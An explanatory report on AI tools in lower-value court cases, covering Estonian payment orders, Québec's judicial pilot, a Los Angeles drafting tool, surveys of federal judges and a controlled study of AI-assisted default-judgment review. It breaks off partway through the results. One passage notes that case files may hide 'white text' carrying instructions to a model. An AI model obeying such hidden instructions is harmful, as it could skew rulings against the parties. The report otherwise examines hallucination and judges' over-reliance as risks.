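# AI assistance in lower-value court cases where a human judge has the final say

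## Lower-value cases and the points where AI can enter them

Courts in several countries are testing AI tools in disputes over modest sums, such as unpaid bills, small loans and faulty goods. The tools check papers, summarise case files or draft rulings. No ruling takes effect until a human judge adopts it and takes responsibility for it. How much this rule protects the parties depends partly on the procedure, because in most lower-value cases the alleged debtor never replies and the court has only one side's account.

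### What counts as lower-value

A lower-value case is a dispute over a modest sum, usually handled under a simplified procedure that limits the amount claimed. The limit differs by country and often by type of claim. In England and Wales, rule 26.9 of the civil court rules makes the small claims track the normal route for claims of up to £10,000. The limit is lower for some claims, at £5,000 for injuries in a typical road accident, £1,500 for other injuries, and £1,000 where a tenant wants repairs. Estonia's limit for payment orders is €8,000, including late-payment penalties, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*.

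In England, a sum below the small claims ceiling does not by itself make a case a small claim. A judge allocates a case to a track only after the defendant has filed a defence, so an undisputed £300 debt never technically becomes a "small claim". A small sum does not always mean a simple procedure either. In California, debt collectors use lawyers, which under state law generally keeps even tiny consumer debts out of small claims court and on the regular civil docket. Between 95 and 99 percent of the people they sue have no lawyer, according to the Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*.

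### Payment orders, default judgments and contested claims

A payment order is a court order to pay an uncontested debt, issued on the creditor's application. It does not take effect if the debtor objects. In Estonia the creditor files online, briefly describing the facts and the evidence it could produce later, and need not attach any documents. The court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. The debtor has 15 days to object (30 if the proposal is sent abroad) and need not give a reason. An objection normally turns the matter into an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court makes the order, and the debtor can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as having received the proposal too late through no fault of their own.

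According to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, Estonian judges concluded that payment orders, though fast, do not suit consumer credit, where the court must check that the lender lent responsibly, and the courts agreed to stop processing those claims this way for the time being. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, explained that a judge in ordinary proceedings assesses whether the facts and the evidence match, which payment order proceedings do not allow.

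A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant in an ordinary lawsuit, given because the defendant did not respond or, in some American courts, did not turn up. In a contested small claim, the defendant responds and a judge hears both sides. In England, these hearings take about an hour and are meant to be manageable without a lawyer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). The special procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27* also limits the costs a party can recover.

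Most money claims are not contested. Between October and December 2025, claimants brought 388,000 money claims in the county courts of England and Wales, nearly half of them for under £500, and defendants contested about 45,000 (Ministry of Justice, *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). In the same three months the courts held 9,600 small claims trials and gave 297,000 judgments, 94% of them by default, or about 29 default judgments for every small claims trial. The default share was also 94% in April to June 2026 (Law Gazette, 2026), when new claims reached a record 571,250 (Legal Futures, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, 2026). Similarly, up to 82% of American debt suits end in default, and often fewer than 4% of defendants have a lawyer (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data*, 2022).

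A defendant's failure to respond does not prove that the debt claim is correct. Some defendants owe the money and have nothing to argue, but others never learn of the case. Karbeling and Hemmons (2023), in *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases*, reviewed the requests to reopen default judgments that the Philadelphia Municipal Court ruled on in 2022. The most common reason people gave for missing the hearing was that they had not received proper notice. Others had misunderstood the forms, had trouble getting to the courthouse or had been sent to the wrong room by court staff. Some said that the debt collector had told them not to bother coming. Only about 1% of people with a default judgment ask to reopen it, so these requests cannot show how common each reason is among the rest.

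### One unpaid bill, from filing to enforcement

In an invented case in England, an energy supplier claims £740 from Anna Nowak for gas and electricity at a flat she rented. Nowak, whose first language is Polish, moved out on 31 March. The last bill runs to 31 May and includes £220 for the two months after she left.

**Filing.** The supplier files electronically, together with many other claims, through the national centre that issues 99% of money claims. (Citizens Advice's *Making a small claim* says a person with a single claim can use an online service or a paper form.) An AI tool could check whether the name and address match the contract, whether the figures add up, and whether anything the law requires is missing. The Pew Charitable Trusts want courts to make businesses show that they are suing the right person, and a tool could help court staff apply a rule like that to thousands of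 claims.

**Notice and reply.** The court sends Nowak a copy of the claim and a response pack, and she has 14 days to respond. She can pay, admit the debt and ask for more time, dispute all or part of it, or do nothing. An AI tool could translate the pack into Polish, and a chatbot could help her write a defence. The Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) reminds judges in England and Wales that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have, and that those litigants rarely have the skills to verify its answers about the law.

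**Default judgment.** If Nowak does nothing, the supplier asks for judgment. For a fixed sum like this one, court staff can enter it without a judge weighing the claim. A tool could first check that the pack went to a valid address and that 14 days have passed. The address matters in Nowak's case because the pack may well have gone to the flat she had left, and nobody but the tool is in a position to notice.

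**Hearing.** Suppose instead that the pack reaches her and she files a defence, with the letter in which she gave notice to her landlord. The court service is making mediation a standard step for claims of this size. If mediation fails, she waits for a trial. The median time from the start of a small claim to trial was 36.1 weeks in late 2025 and 41 weeks in April to June 2026. Before the hearing, a tool could summarise the file for the judge. It could also recommend an answer to a legal or factual question, such as whether Nowak owes anything for April and May, or draft a ruling for the judge to adopt, change or discard.

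**Enforcement.** A judgment does not by itself get the creditor paid. If Nowak loses and does not pay, the supplier has to apply again, for example for bailiffs to take and sell her belongings or for deductions from her wages. *Enforcement* (2025), a report by the Civil Justice Council, the public body that advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, distinguishes getting a judgment from getting a remedy and finds that the enforcement stage performs poorly. At the end of 2025 the register of judgments held 5.4 million entries, and Registry Trust classed 88.2% of them as unsatisfied. An AI tool could sort enforcement applications or summarise what is known of a debtor's finances, but one that only speeds up judgments does little for a creditor whose debtor cannot pay.

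### From translating to deciding

The table ranks these tasks by how far each one usually shapes the outcome, with the weakest influence at the top.

| Task | What the tool would produce in the Nowak claim | What the judge still does |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | The claim in Polish | Everything |
| Summarise | One page on the contract, the bills and the defence | Reads the file, weighs it and rules |
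| Check | A note that proof of delivery is missing, or that the supplier has met a given legal requirement | Decides whether a defect matters |
| Recommend | "Nowak owes £520" | Accepts or rejects the answer, then writes the ruling |
| Draft | The full text of a proposed ruling | Adopts, changes or discards it |
| Decide | A ruling that takes effect at once | Nothing, unless somebody appeals |

The judge has the final say after drafting and before the case is decided. Nothing the tool produces, up to and including the draft, has legal force until a judge adopts it.

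Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 follows much the same order, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). Translation, transcription, the removal of personal data and some help with drafting come early. Evidence analysis, summaries and draft decisions in standard cases come in a second phase, and judges keep final responsibility. Estonian payment orders are already close to the bottom of the table, since software generates them and people check points such as jurisdiction and delivery. The Judiciary in England and Wales is more cautious. It considers summarising useful, provided that the judge takes care over accuracy, but advises against using AI for legal research and analysis. Judges there must always read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.

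The ranking holds only for the usual case. A summary that leaves out Nowak's letter can cost her £220, just as a bad draft can, if the judge relies on the summary and never opens the file. Where nobody files a defence, a simple check on delivery may matter more than any draft, because it may be the only scrutiny the claim gets.

### Why the tool's text can be wrong

Many of the newer tools for summarising, recommending and drafting run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in reply to instructions. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word or part of a word. In use, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the instructions and everything written so far. It writes a whole draft ruling by adding one of the likely pieces and repeating the calculation.

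Likely text is often true because much of the training material was accurate, but the calculation does not include looking up facts. A legal citation has a regular format, with two names, a year and a number, and a model can fill in that format with a case that no court ever heard. This is a hallucination: a statement, quotation or citation that an LLM presents as real but that is false or does not exist. Hallucination is a particular risk with private facts. Anna Nowak's tenancy appears nowhere in the training text, so a judge who asked when she left the flat, without supplying the file, might get a plausible but invented date.

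Retrieval is the usual way to make hallucinations rarer and easier to catch. A search program finds the passages in the case file that bear on the question, and the system gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The model can then produce a cited recommendation, which links to the exact passage it is based on so that the judge can check it quickly.

Errors can still occur. The search may return the supplier's bills but not Nowak's letter. The model still works by prediction, so it may produce "31 May" from a passage that gives 31 March, or link to a genuine passage that does not support the point. The file may also contain "white text", which the Judiciary warns judges about. This is wording hidden in a document, for instance in white letters on a white page. A human reader does not see it, but the computer processes it, and it may contain instructions to the model.

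Whether an error of this kind gets into the ruling depends on the judge. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A judge with a long list of cases and a recommendation for £740 may not open the link. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or proposal on a later judgment. It can affect even a judge who has noticed a mistake. Having seen £740 first, the judge may reduce the sum only a little, where a colleague who began with Nowak's letter would have awarded £520.

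Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer to a question that the person would have answered correctly alone. To measure it, researchers have to compare answers given with AI to answers given without it. A court that records only how often its judges agree with the tool cannot detect over-reliance, since judges will also agree when the tool is right.

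## What courts have put into use: official records and surveys

Courts that have officially adopted AI mostly use it for lighter tasks, such as transcribing hearings, translating and finding provisions of law. A few are testing tools that draft rulings. Their published results consist of session counts, test scores and judges' views, which cannot show whether rulings became more accurate.

| Court | Cases | What the software does | Who decides | Published results |
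|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnu County Court, Estonia | Payment orders up to €8,000 | Produces and issues the order | A judge only if the debtor objects | Share of all civil cases |
| Superior Court of Québec | Preparatory work in every field the court hears | Edits, translates, finds provisions | The judge, who writes the ruling | Test scores, session counts, survey of 19 judges |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | Civil motions, often with long filings | Summarises, researches, drafts provisional rulings | The judge, who must review and edit the draft | None by May 2026 |
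| Riverside County Superior Court, California | Civil and inheritance cases | Drafts research memos | The judge | None by May 2026 |

Only the Estonian procedure is specifically for lower-value cases, and it is also the one where software comes closest to deciding.

### Estonia's "robot judge" and its payment orders

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* published an article about an Estonian project to design a "robot judge". After continued questions, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a short statement in February 2022, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called the article misleading. The ministry wrote that Estonia had no such project and that its public sector had no ambition to develop a robot judge. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, including some procedural decisions, and to have parties enter data directly instead of filing documents.

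In 2022 court officials still ran Estonia's payment order procedure, but software monitored the deadlines and generated and sent every document. Officials checked a few things by hand, such as the debtor's address. Nobody had to sign the documents, and the court kept no paper file. Around half of all Estonian civil cases went through the payment order department.

The procedure works much the same way today, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Creditors must apply through the national e-File system, and the Payment Order Department of the Pärnu County Court handles the applications. The creditor can enforce the resulting order like a judgment. Parties learn that their case follows an expedited procedure, but the official description does not expressly mention that the first decision is semi-automated.

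None of this requires a language model. The creditor attaches no evidence, so the software only has to put the names, sums and dates from the application into a standard order. It will repeat a false claim or an outdated address exactly as the creditor entered it, but it will not invent a contract, as a language model might.

Here, a judge considers the claim only if the debtor objects. The ministry's figure of half of all civil cases shows how much work the department takes off the judges, but not how many debtors paid money they did not owe.

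Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, said in 2020 that AI might one day resolve some standard matters entirely, with people involved only in disputes and appeals. Payment orders already work almost this way, using ordinary automation.

Estonian courts use machine learning for other work. A speech recognition system called Salme transcribes hearings with a delay of a few seconds and a reported accuracy of about 92%, and clerks correct the text. If that figure refers to words, roughly one word in twelve needs correcting. A second program, Krat, removes personal data from judgments before publication. At first it misidentified names, addresses and personal identification numbers, so court staff had to review its work, but the error rate later fell. An assistant that summarises one document at a time is also being tested in the digital case file system.

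Judges and lawyers may also use AI outside these official tools. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at the Estonian justice ministry, said in July 2025 that nobody really knows how legal professionals use free, general-purpose AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no reported case of an Estonian judge informally drafting a judgment with AI, but a judge who did so would have little reason to report it.

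### Québec's nine narrow tools

The Superior Court of Québec, the province's general trial court, set up an AI pilot partly because several of its judges were already using ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools on their own, with no rules on confidentiality or checking. When the court surveyed 13 of the judges who were about to take part, nine said they used AI regularly or occasionally, and only one had never used it. The court's evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), is the most detailed official record of a court's experience with LLMs described here.

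The pilot ran for 98 days, from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. Forty-two judges volunteered. The court sorted them by field of law, region and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random, about 11% of its bench. Small claims in Québec go to a different court, so the pilot did not include them.

The court built nine "agents", each a chatbot set up for a single kind of task. One revised texts and another translated between French and English. Four found articles in particular statutes, such as the Civil Code, and quoted them word for word. The rest dealt with citations, computer problems and the Blue Book, an internal guide to family law.

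The court switched off web browsing and, to reduce hallucinations, limited how much text an agent could take in and produce. It configured the agents to refuse requests to draft a judgment, help with a decision, interpret the law, write a legal opinion or summarise a long text. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* also excludes draft judgments from what the project provides. Each session opened with a reminder to verify the output.

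Judges were also told not to give the agents personal or confidential information from ongoing cases, because the court could not guarantee that the data would be processed entirely in Canada. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the tasks that would matter most in a dispute like the £740 energy bill, where a tool would have to read the contract, the bills and the tenant's letter.

To test quality, the court's team wrote ten questions for each agent and graded the answers out of ten.

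| Agent | Sessions | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Assistant | 479 | 9.3 |
| Translator | 154 | 9.8 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | 8.9 |
| Civil Code of Québec | 54 | 9.0 |
| IT Technician | 40 | 8.6 |
| Blue Book 2.0 | 38 | 7.0 |
| Citation Agent | 33 | 8.8 |
| Criminal Code | 17 | 7.8 |
| Bankruptcy Act | 11 | 9.0 |

Judges mostly used the writing and translation agents, which accounted for 71% of the 893 sessions. The court writes that use of every agent grew, but its figures show declines of 15% for the Criminal Code agent and 45% for the Bankruptcy Act agent. In a survey after two months, 71% of the 17 judges who responded considered a rival tool, the CAIJ Companion developed by Québec's legal information centre, more reliable for legal research.

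The agents that quoted legislation or the Blue Book quoted them accurately in every test, and lost points mainly for leaving things out. The Blue Book agent gave a complete answer to only four questions in ten, and the Criminal Code agent's scores ranged from 3 to 9. An exact quotation can still mislead a judge if the tool omits an exception in the next article.

The scores probably overstate how well the agents perform. The people who ran the project wrote the questions, graded the answers against their subjective expectations, and allowed a follow-up prompt when the first reply was incomplete. The court warns that judges ask messier questions and may get worse answers.

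#### One invented first name

The tests caught one hallucination. The Citation Agent, whose job was to put legal references into the court's standard format, invented the first name of the author of a journal article. It scored zero on that question and ten on the other nine. (Those marks average 9.0, although the court reports 8.8.)

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all tests and everyday use, and calls the problem marginal next to 893 sessions. But it could count only the errors that somebody noticed, so the true number may be higher by an unknown amount. For example, an invented first name looks like any other, and a judge who does not look up the article will not catch it. Users gave the Citation Agent a 90.9% approval rate, but the court suggests that they may not have noticed its rare failures.

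Just before the planned launch, the model behind Microsoft Copilot changed from what the court calls GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. The agents behaved differently enough that the team had to test all of them again, which delayed the launch by several weeks. The Superior Court of Québec's short summary places the update in the middle of the project, but the full report puts it at the start. Later bugs forced the team to reconfigure and retest some agents, which interrupted the service.

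When a court buys access to a model it does not control, its test scores apply only to the version tested, so someone has to notice each update and repeat the tests. The Superior Court has no AI specialists of its own and needs the justice ministry's permission to hire any. The ministry provided the computer environment and validated its security. But the court did not want the ministry's technical choices to influence what judges saw, so it could not share information freely with the people best placed to help. The court now considers in-house expertise a condition for any permanent system.

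#### What 19 judges reported

Nineteen of the 22 judges answered the final survey. Of these, 16 said the agents helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 16 said the agents were useful without undermining their professional judgment. Twelve wanted the court to offer the tools to all its judges. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision.

Judges can be anchored without noticing it, so this last answer is weak evidence. The agents also had little chance to influence decisions, since they did not see case files or propose outcomes. The answer is better evidence that judges accepted the rules, but even that is uncertain. Six of the 19 said they had used the agents to summarise texts or documents, although the agents were supposed to refuse long ones.

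Nine judges said answers needed significant checking before they could use them, and four said the agents had sometimes sent them in the wrong direction. In the survey after two months, 29% reported significant time savings and 47% moderate savings, but 65% said their workload had stayed about the same. The court did not time any of the work, so it cannot tell whether the checking offset some of the time saved.

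The court had planned a control group but dropped it because weekly meetings and individual support already took up too much staff time. It relied on staggered access instead. Of the judges who answered the survey, seven had the tools throughout, six lost access before the end, and six started late. All seven with full access called the experience positive, as did five of the six late starters but only one of the six who lost access.

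The court concluded that continuous access matters more than an early start. With groups this small, it is just as plausible that people rate a trial lower when they lose access to the tool. Only two of the six said they noticed a gap in their work afterwards.

The court acknowledges most of these limits. Its participants were volunteers, it had no comparison group of judges working without AI, and it could not measure the effect on the quality of decisions from its session data. That would have required other judges to prepare comparable cases without the tools, and someone to grade both sets of rulings without knowing which was which.

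### Los Angeles and an AI clerk that drafts rulings

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is testing software for the task that Québec prohibited. The software, sold by a company called Learned Hand, summarises motions, researches the law and drafts tentative rulings. In California, a tentative ruling is a judge's provisional answer to a motion, which the judge can change before making it final.

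Shlomo Klapper, a former clerk at a federal appeals court, founded the company in 2024 and describes the product as an AI clerk. The judge uploads the case materials, and the software organises the record and prepares an analysis suited to the type of motion, using a combination of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It can also draft a ruling in the judge's style, based on samples of the judge's writing.

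Learned Hand says every output links to its source in the case file. Klapper told reporters that a process called "Deep Verify" then compares each sentence of a draft with the case law it cites (*Los Angeles Times*, *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*). In effect, the company promises a draft along with cited recommendations. It says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026 (CalMatters, *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026).

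The pilot began in February 2026 with six civil judges and their research attorneys. The court has nearly 600 judges and other judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, or about $52,000 for each of the six judges, and runs into early 2027.

The motions include requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements. These filings can run to hundreds of pages, and Klapper recalls cases that sat on his desk for most of a year because he did not have five spare hours to read them. Lower-value cases such as unpaid bills tend to have short files, so any gain would have to come from saving a few minutes on each of a very large number of them, which the Los Angeles contract does not test. A controlled experiment on debt default judgments, also in Los Angeles, is closer to the ordinary lower-value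 case.

#### Who reads the draft, and who knows about it

The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, has said that generative AI will not make judicial decisions and that the court limits it to administrative or research support. The announcement quoting him also lists drafting among the tool's functions. The court's spokesman compares the tool to the research attorneys and law clerks who have long prepared drafts for judges.

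The editing rule is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a judge can satisfy it by changing one sentence. Under California's court rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't have to. The court's own policy requires disclosure only when AI has written the whole document, so a judge who edits the draft as required does not have to tell the parties that AI was used.

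It is unclear whether the court has used the tool on live cases. Slayton told CalMatters that the six judges and their attorneys were mainly using it for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions it had already decided, and that full implementation was months or even years away. The contract allows tests on live cases, and the court refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew it was testing the tool on their cases.

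What the pilot can show depends on which account is right. A test on old motions is safe for the parties and lets the court compare the draft with a ruling that a judge wrote unaided, but agreement between the two does not prove that either is correct. Only a test on undecided motions can reveal anchoring, which worries some Los Angeles judges.

The court evaluates the tool every quarter and says it applies the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. The contract includes a roadmap for extending the tool to criminal and family cases, but officials would not describe the criteria for doing so in detail. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, said she had learned only recently that the tool might be used outside the civil division.

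The Michigan Supreme Court also began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025, to review applications for permission to appeal. It signed its contract after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*. This is a sensible first test, but it has the same limitation as a test on old motions in Los Angeles.

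Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, has made more modest use of the tool. Under a $10,000 agreement, seven attorneys who work for the court on civil and inheritance cases use it, mainly to draft research memos. The court's executive officer said they were not using it for tentative rulings, and that the court had set no criteria for expansion because it was still finding out whether the tool helped its staff at all.

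Much of this became public only because CalMatters filed public records requests with courts across California. Most of the state's superior courts now have a policy on generative AI, which the Judicial Council required them to adopt before using the technology. Of the 51 courts that had replied, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. A list of tools in use does not show how often judges rely on them or for which cases.

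### An AI arbitrator for comparison

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, gives AI a larger role. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct that summary. It then analyses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

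Courts could most usefully borrow the step that lets parties correct the summary. A party who sees the summary can point out that it omits a letter before anyone relies on it, whereas a litigant in Los Angeles may never learn that a summary exists. But this step works only when both parties take part, and in most debt cases the defendant is absent. Unlike defendants in debt cases, arbitrating parties have also chosen the system. The association sells the AI arbitrator service, so its claims that the service saves time and money are weak evidence of what a court would save.

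### What American federal judges say they use

Pilots show which uses a court has approved, but surveys are needed to learn what judges do day to day. Early answers came mostly from enthusiasts. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a report by the National Center for State Courts, an organisation that supports state courts, in which every judge used generative AI. But the researchers had looked for early adopters, so the finding can't be generalised to all judges.

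For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 serving federal judges, drew 502 at random from four types of court and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Of those, 112 (22.3%) responded. Few of these judges handle lower-value cases, since ordinary debt claims in the United States go mostly to state courts. Bankruptcy judges, who deal with people and companies unable to pay their debts, probably come closest.

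Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) takes its headline from the finding that just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. That figure includes the fifth of respondents who use AI only "rarely". Across all respondents, 22.4% use it every week or every day, as do about a third of the bankruptcy judges who answered (10 of 31). The most common tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used at least once, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

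The judges' answers are not fully consistent. When asked about specific tools, 38.4% said they had never used any of them at work, but when asked about tasks a little later, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges account for the difference, including three who had just reported using a tool weekly. Some may have forgotten, and others may not count an occasional search as "using AI". The researchers deliberately did not define AI, so one judge might count a feature built into Westlaw and another might not. One respondent reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who did.

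Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, 30% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Only two used it to draft documents that become part of a case, such as orders and opinions, and three to edit them. Five said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. The survey had no follow-up question about what those two meant. These answers suggest that AI-drafted rulings, which worry critics, were rare in federal courts at the end of 2025, though judges may have underreported them.

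Law clerks may use AI more than judges do. Judges reported that other staff used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, but several said they did not know what their staff did. A judge can therefore adopt a clerk's draft without knowing that AI wrote part of it, and a rule that judges must check AI output does not help much in that case. A fifth of judges formally prohibit staff from using AI, a third permit it, and a quarter have no official policy. Nearly half said that court administrators had offered no training.

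Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error for the whole sample at up to nine percentage points, but random sampling does not correct for any bias caused by the 390 judges who did not reply. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, and those who use it discreetly may have chosen not to, despite a promise of confidentiality. The researchers do not claim to know which effect is stronger. Their figures for appeals judges come from six people, too few to represent that group as a whole.

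The survey also does not measure the time judges save or lose. Some judges have told other researchers that AI creates new inefficiencies because they have to verify its output, according to WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026). Whether AI saves a court time depends on how long that checking takes, and judges can shorten it by checking less.

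The researchers also did not ask whether AI had made any ruling better or worse. The closest thing to a comparison is one judge's anecdote about a law clerk who wrote a memo on a legal question and then, out of curiosity, put the same question to an AI tool. The AI version cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. The clerk caught the fakes because she had already done the research, which is work courts hope AI will save. The judge did not know which tool she had used, so the anecdote cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

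## A controlled experiment: AI-assisted review of debt default judgments in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared people who did a routine lower-value task with AI to people who did the same task without it, which neither the Québec pilot nor the surveys of judges did. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which is also trying out Learned Hand's drafting software. They built the Default Assistant, a tool that checks the papers in debt cases where the defendant never answered, and had law students review such cases with or without it.

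Students with the tool made fewer mistakes and worked faster. But most of the mistakes they avoided were wrongly objecting to correct paperwork, and they caught only slightly more of the defects that can harm a debtor.

### Defects in 188 default judgments

Many American debt suits come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid consumer debts from the original lenders and try to collect them, so consumers may not recognise the name of the company suing them. In the four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt suits in 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

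Under a California law that took effect in 2014, a debt buyer cannot get a default judgment without sworn business records that establish certain facts (Judicial Council of California, 2017). If the records don't meet these requirements, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" and may dismiss the case, according to the statute's text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The reviewer therefore has a list of facts to confirm, which makes the work suitable for software.

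Court staff in Los Angeles manually review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Only about 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so the staff are usually the only people looking for problems. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, a figure they calculated by dividing weekly staff hours by the weekly number of requests. The average file has about 55 pages, so an attorney who opened every page would have about four seconds for each.

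To find out what gets through, the researchers drew a random sample of 200 debt-buyer cases filed in 2023 and 2024 and removed 12 that were mislabelled or incompletely checked. The court had granted default judgment in all the remaining 188. A lawyer on the team trained law students working as research assistants to check each file against guidelines written with the court's judges and attorneys. Three students checked each file independently, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The students took about 14 minutes per case.

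In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim past California's four-year time limit or a file without essential evidence. In 10%, the amounts in the complaint and in the request for judgment did not match, and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the creditor should have corrected its papers first. One case can have several defects, so these shares can overlap.

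The 4% is seven or eight cases, and with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. Worledge and colleagues estimate that Los Angeles may enter more than a thousand wrong judgments a year, which is roughly 4% of 30,000. The Debt Collection Lab counted 41,478 default judgments in Los Angeles County debt suits between July 2022 and March 2025, or about 15,000 a year, and 4% of that would be about 600. The lab's count may miss judgments entered later in the most recent suits, so 600 could be too low.

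About half the audit's sample consisted of cases the researchers had picked because the creditor had requested a default judgment, whether or not the court granted it. The court refused none of these requests on the grounds the audit covered, although six cases had defects that should have blocked the judgment. The Pew Charitable Trusts describe similar research from Connecticut and Minnesota, where courts also have document rules for debt suits but may not be checking the documents thoroughly. Virginia and Washington passed document rules of this kind in 2026.

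The research assistants only compared documents with one another, so neither a defect nor a clean file shows whether the debtor owed the money. Two assistants agreed on the last payment date requirement in 88% of cases and on the other requirements in 90% to 100%. Some of this agreement is easy to reach because most files are in order. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 for requirements where they found any defects, a range conventionally called moderate to substantial. These figures understate the reliability of the final answers because they leave out the third opinion.

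### How the Default Assistant works

The Default Assistant checks seven requirements, which the researchers identified with the court.

| Requirement | What the papers must show |
|---|---|
| Last payment date | When the debtor last paid, with evidence, and that the creditor sued within four years of that date |
| Charge-off balance | How much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, with evidence |
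| Debtor's address | The debtor's name and the last address known to the lender that wrote off the debt, with evidence |
| Chain of title | Every company that has bought the debt since then, with evidence |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer |
| Sworn declaration | A statement under penalty of perjury by someone with personal knowledge of the records |
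| Request matches complaint | That the creditor is not asking for more money, interest or costs than its complaint claimed |

The researchers split each requirement into narrower questions, and a case that fails any of them fails the requirement. The software processes a file in six steps.

1. It converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text. The researchers chose a Microsoft service for this because it preserves tables and headings.
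2. It divides the text by page and turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that pages on similar subjects have similar lists.
3. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages whose lists are closest to the question's.
4. An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables from those pages that are needed to answer the question.
5. Ordinary text-matching software searches for each quotation in the original file. It tolerates small differences, replaces the model's version with the exact wording from the file, and discards any quotation it cannot find.
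6. GPT-4.1 receives the remaining quotations and produces a cited recommendation. This consists of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation with links to the quotations.

In one example from the study, the reviewer must decide whether the complaint gives a last payment date. The screen shows "Satisfied", an explanation that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, and the sentence from the complaint that contains the date. A link opens the page with the sentence highlighted. The reviewer then chooses "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

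Step 5 is the main protection against hallucination. The software discards invented quotations because it cannot find them in the file, and it corrects a miscopied date by substituting the file's text. But nothing checks the explanation GPT-4.1 writes around the quotations. Step 3 can also miss a relevant page, although Worledge and colleagues report that this was rare in the 20 cases they used for development.

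The researchers chose quotations over plain explanations because earlier studies had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers more often when they see its reasoning without evidence they can check. They also cite an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

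### The trial

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a Los Angeles research attorney who specialises in default judgments. The students practised on acceptable and unacceptable cases and received printed reference materials. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant, in separate rooms, and neither group knew what the other was doing.

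Each student had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases, chosen at random from the 168 that the researchers had not used for development. Both groups worked on a website that displayed the case files, a timer and the same list of requirements. The only difference was that one group also saw the AI's recommendations and citations. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Most requirements were in fact satisfied, so this rule probably raised the scores of slow reviewers, who were more likely to be in the group without AI.

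With 12 cases each, 66 students would produce 792 reviews, or about 396 per group. The analysis uses 204 per group, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the researchers left out reviews for a reason related to the students' performance, the results could be biased in either direction.

### Accuracy and time

Students without AI answered about 88.4% of the requirements correctly, and students with AI about 93.7%. This gain of 5.3 percentage points is a 6.0% improvement relative to the 88.4% without AI. It also means 46% fewer mistakes, since the share of wrong answers fell from 11.6% to 6.3%.

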